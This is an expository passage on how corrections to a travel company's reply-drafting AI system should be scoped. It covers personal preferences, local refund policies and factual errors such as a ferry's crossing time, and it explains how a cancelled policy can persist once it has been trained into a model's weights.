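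Three corrections to the drafting system could look alike on a reviewer's screen and still belong to quite different sets of later cases.

| Correction | Should reach | Should not reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep your replies to me short" (a personal preference) | this guest's later messages | other guests |
| "Full refund after an evacuation order" (a local policy) | all the company's guests while the policy is in force | other companies that use the same model |
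| "The ferry takes two hours, not one" (a factual error) | everyone who asks, and every answer that depends on the crossing time | questions about other ferries |

Treating a personal preference as a general one can do more harm than ignoring it. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users, 36% wanted concise replies, 50% wanted fuller ones and 14% showed no clear preference. Training the model to be brief for everyone would please the first group but make replies worse for the larger second group. Storing the preference in a note on the user's account avoids this, and the user can read and delete the note. Even then, the note may be applied too broadly, since some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but only the main points in everyday advice.

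A local policy needs an owner and often an end date, so it belongs in a rule or guideline that the company controls. If the policy were trained into a model that several companies share, the model would give other companies' guests the same refund.

A factual error affects the widest range of later questions, and the wording of those questions matters least. A guest who asks how long the ferry crossing takes needs the corrected time, and so does a guest who asks whether the noon ferry will get her to the island by one. If the system takes crossing times from a shared timetable, correcting the timetable fixes the answers to both questions. Correcting only the reply leaves the error in the timetable, so the next guest will get the wrong time again.

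A correction stored in one place can also end up in another. If the company trains its model on last year's approved replies, the evacuation policy will enter the weights even though somebody stored it as a rule. Cancelling the rule will not remove the policy from the model, so the company would also have to remove the replies that followed the old policy from the training data, or add newer ones that contradict them.
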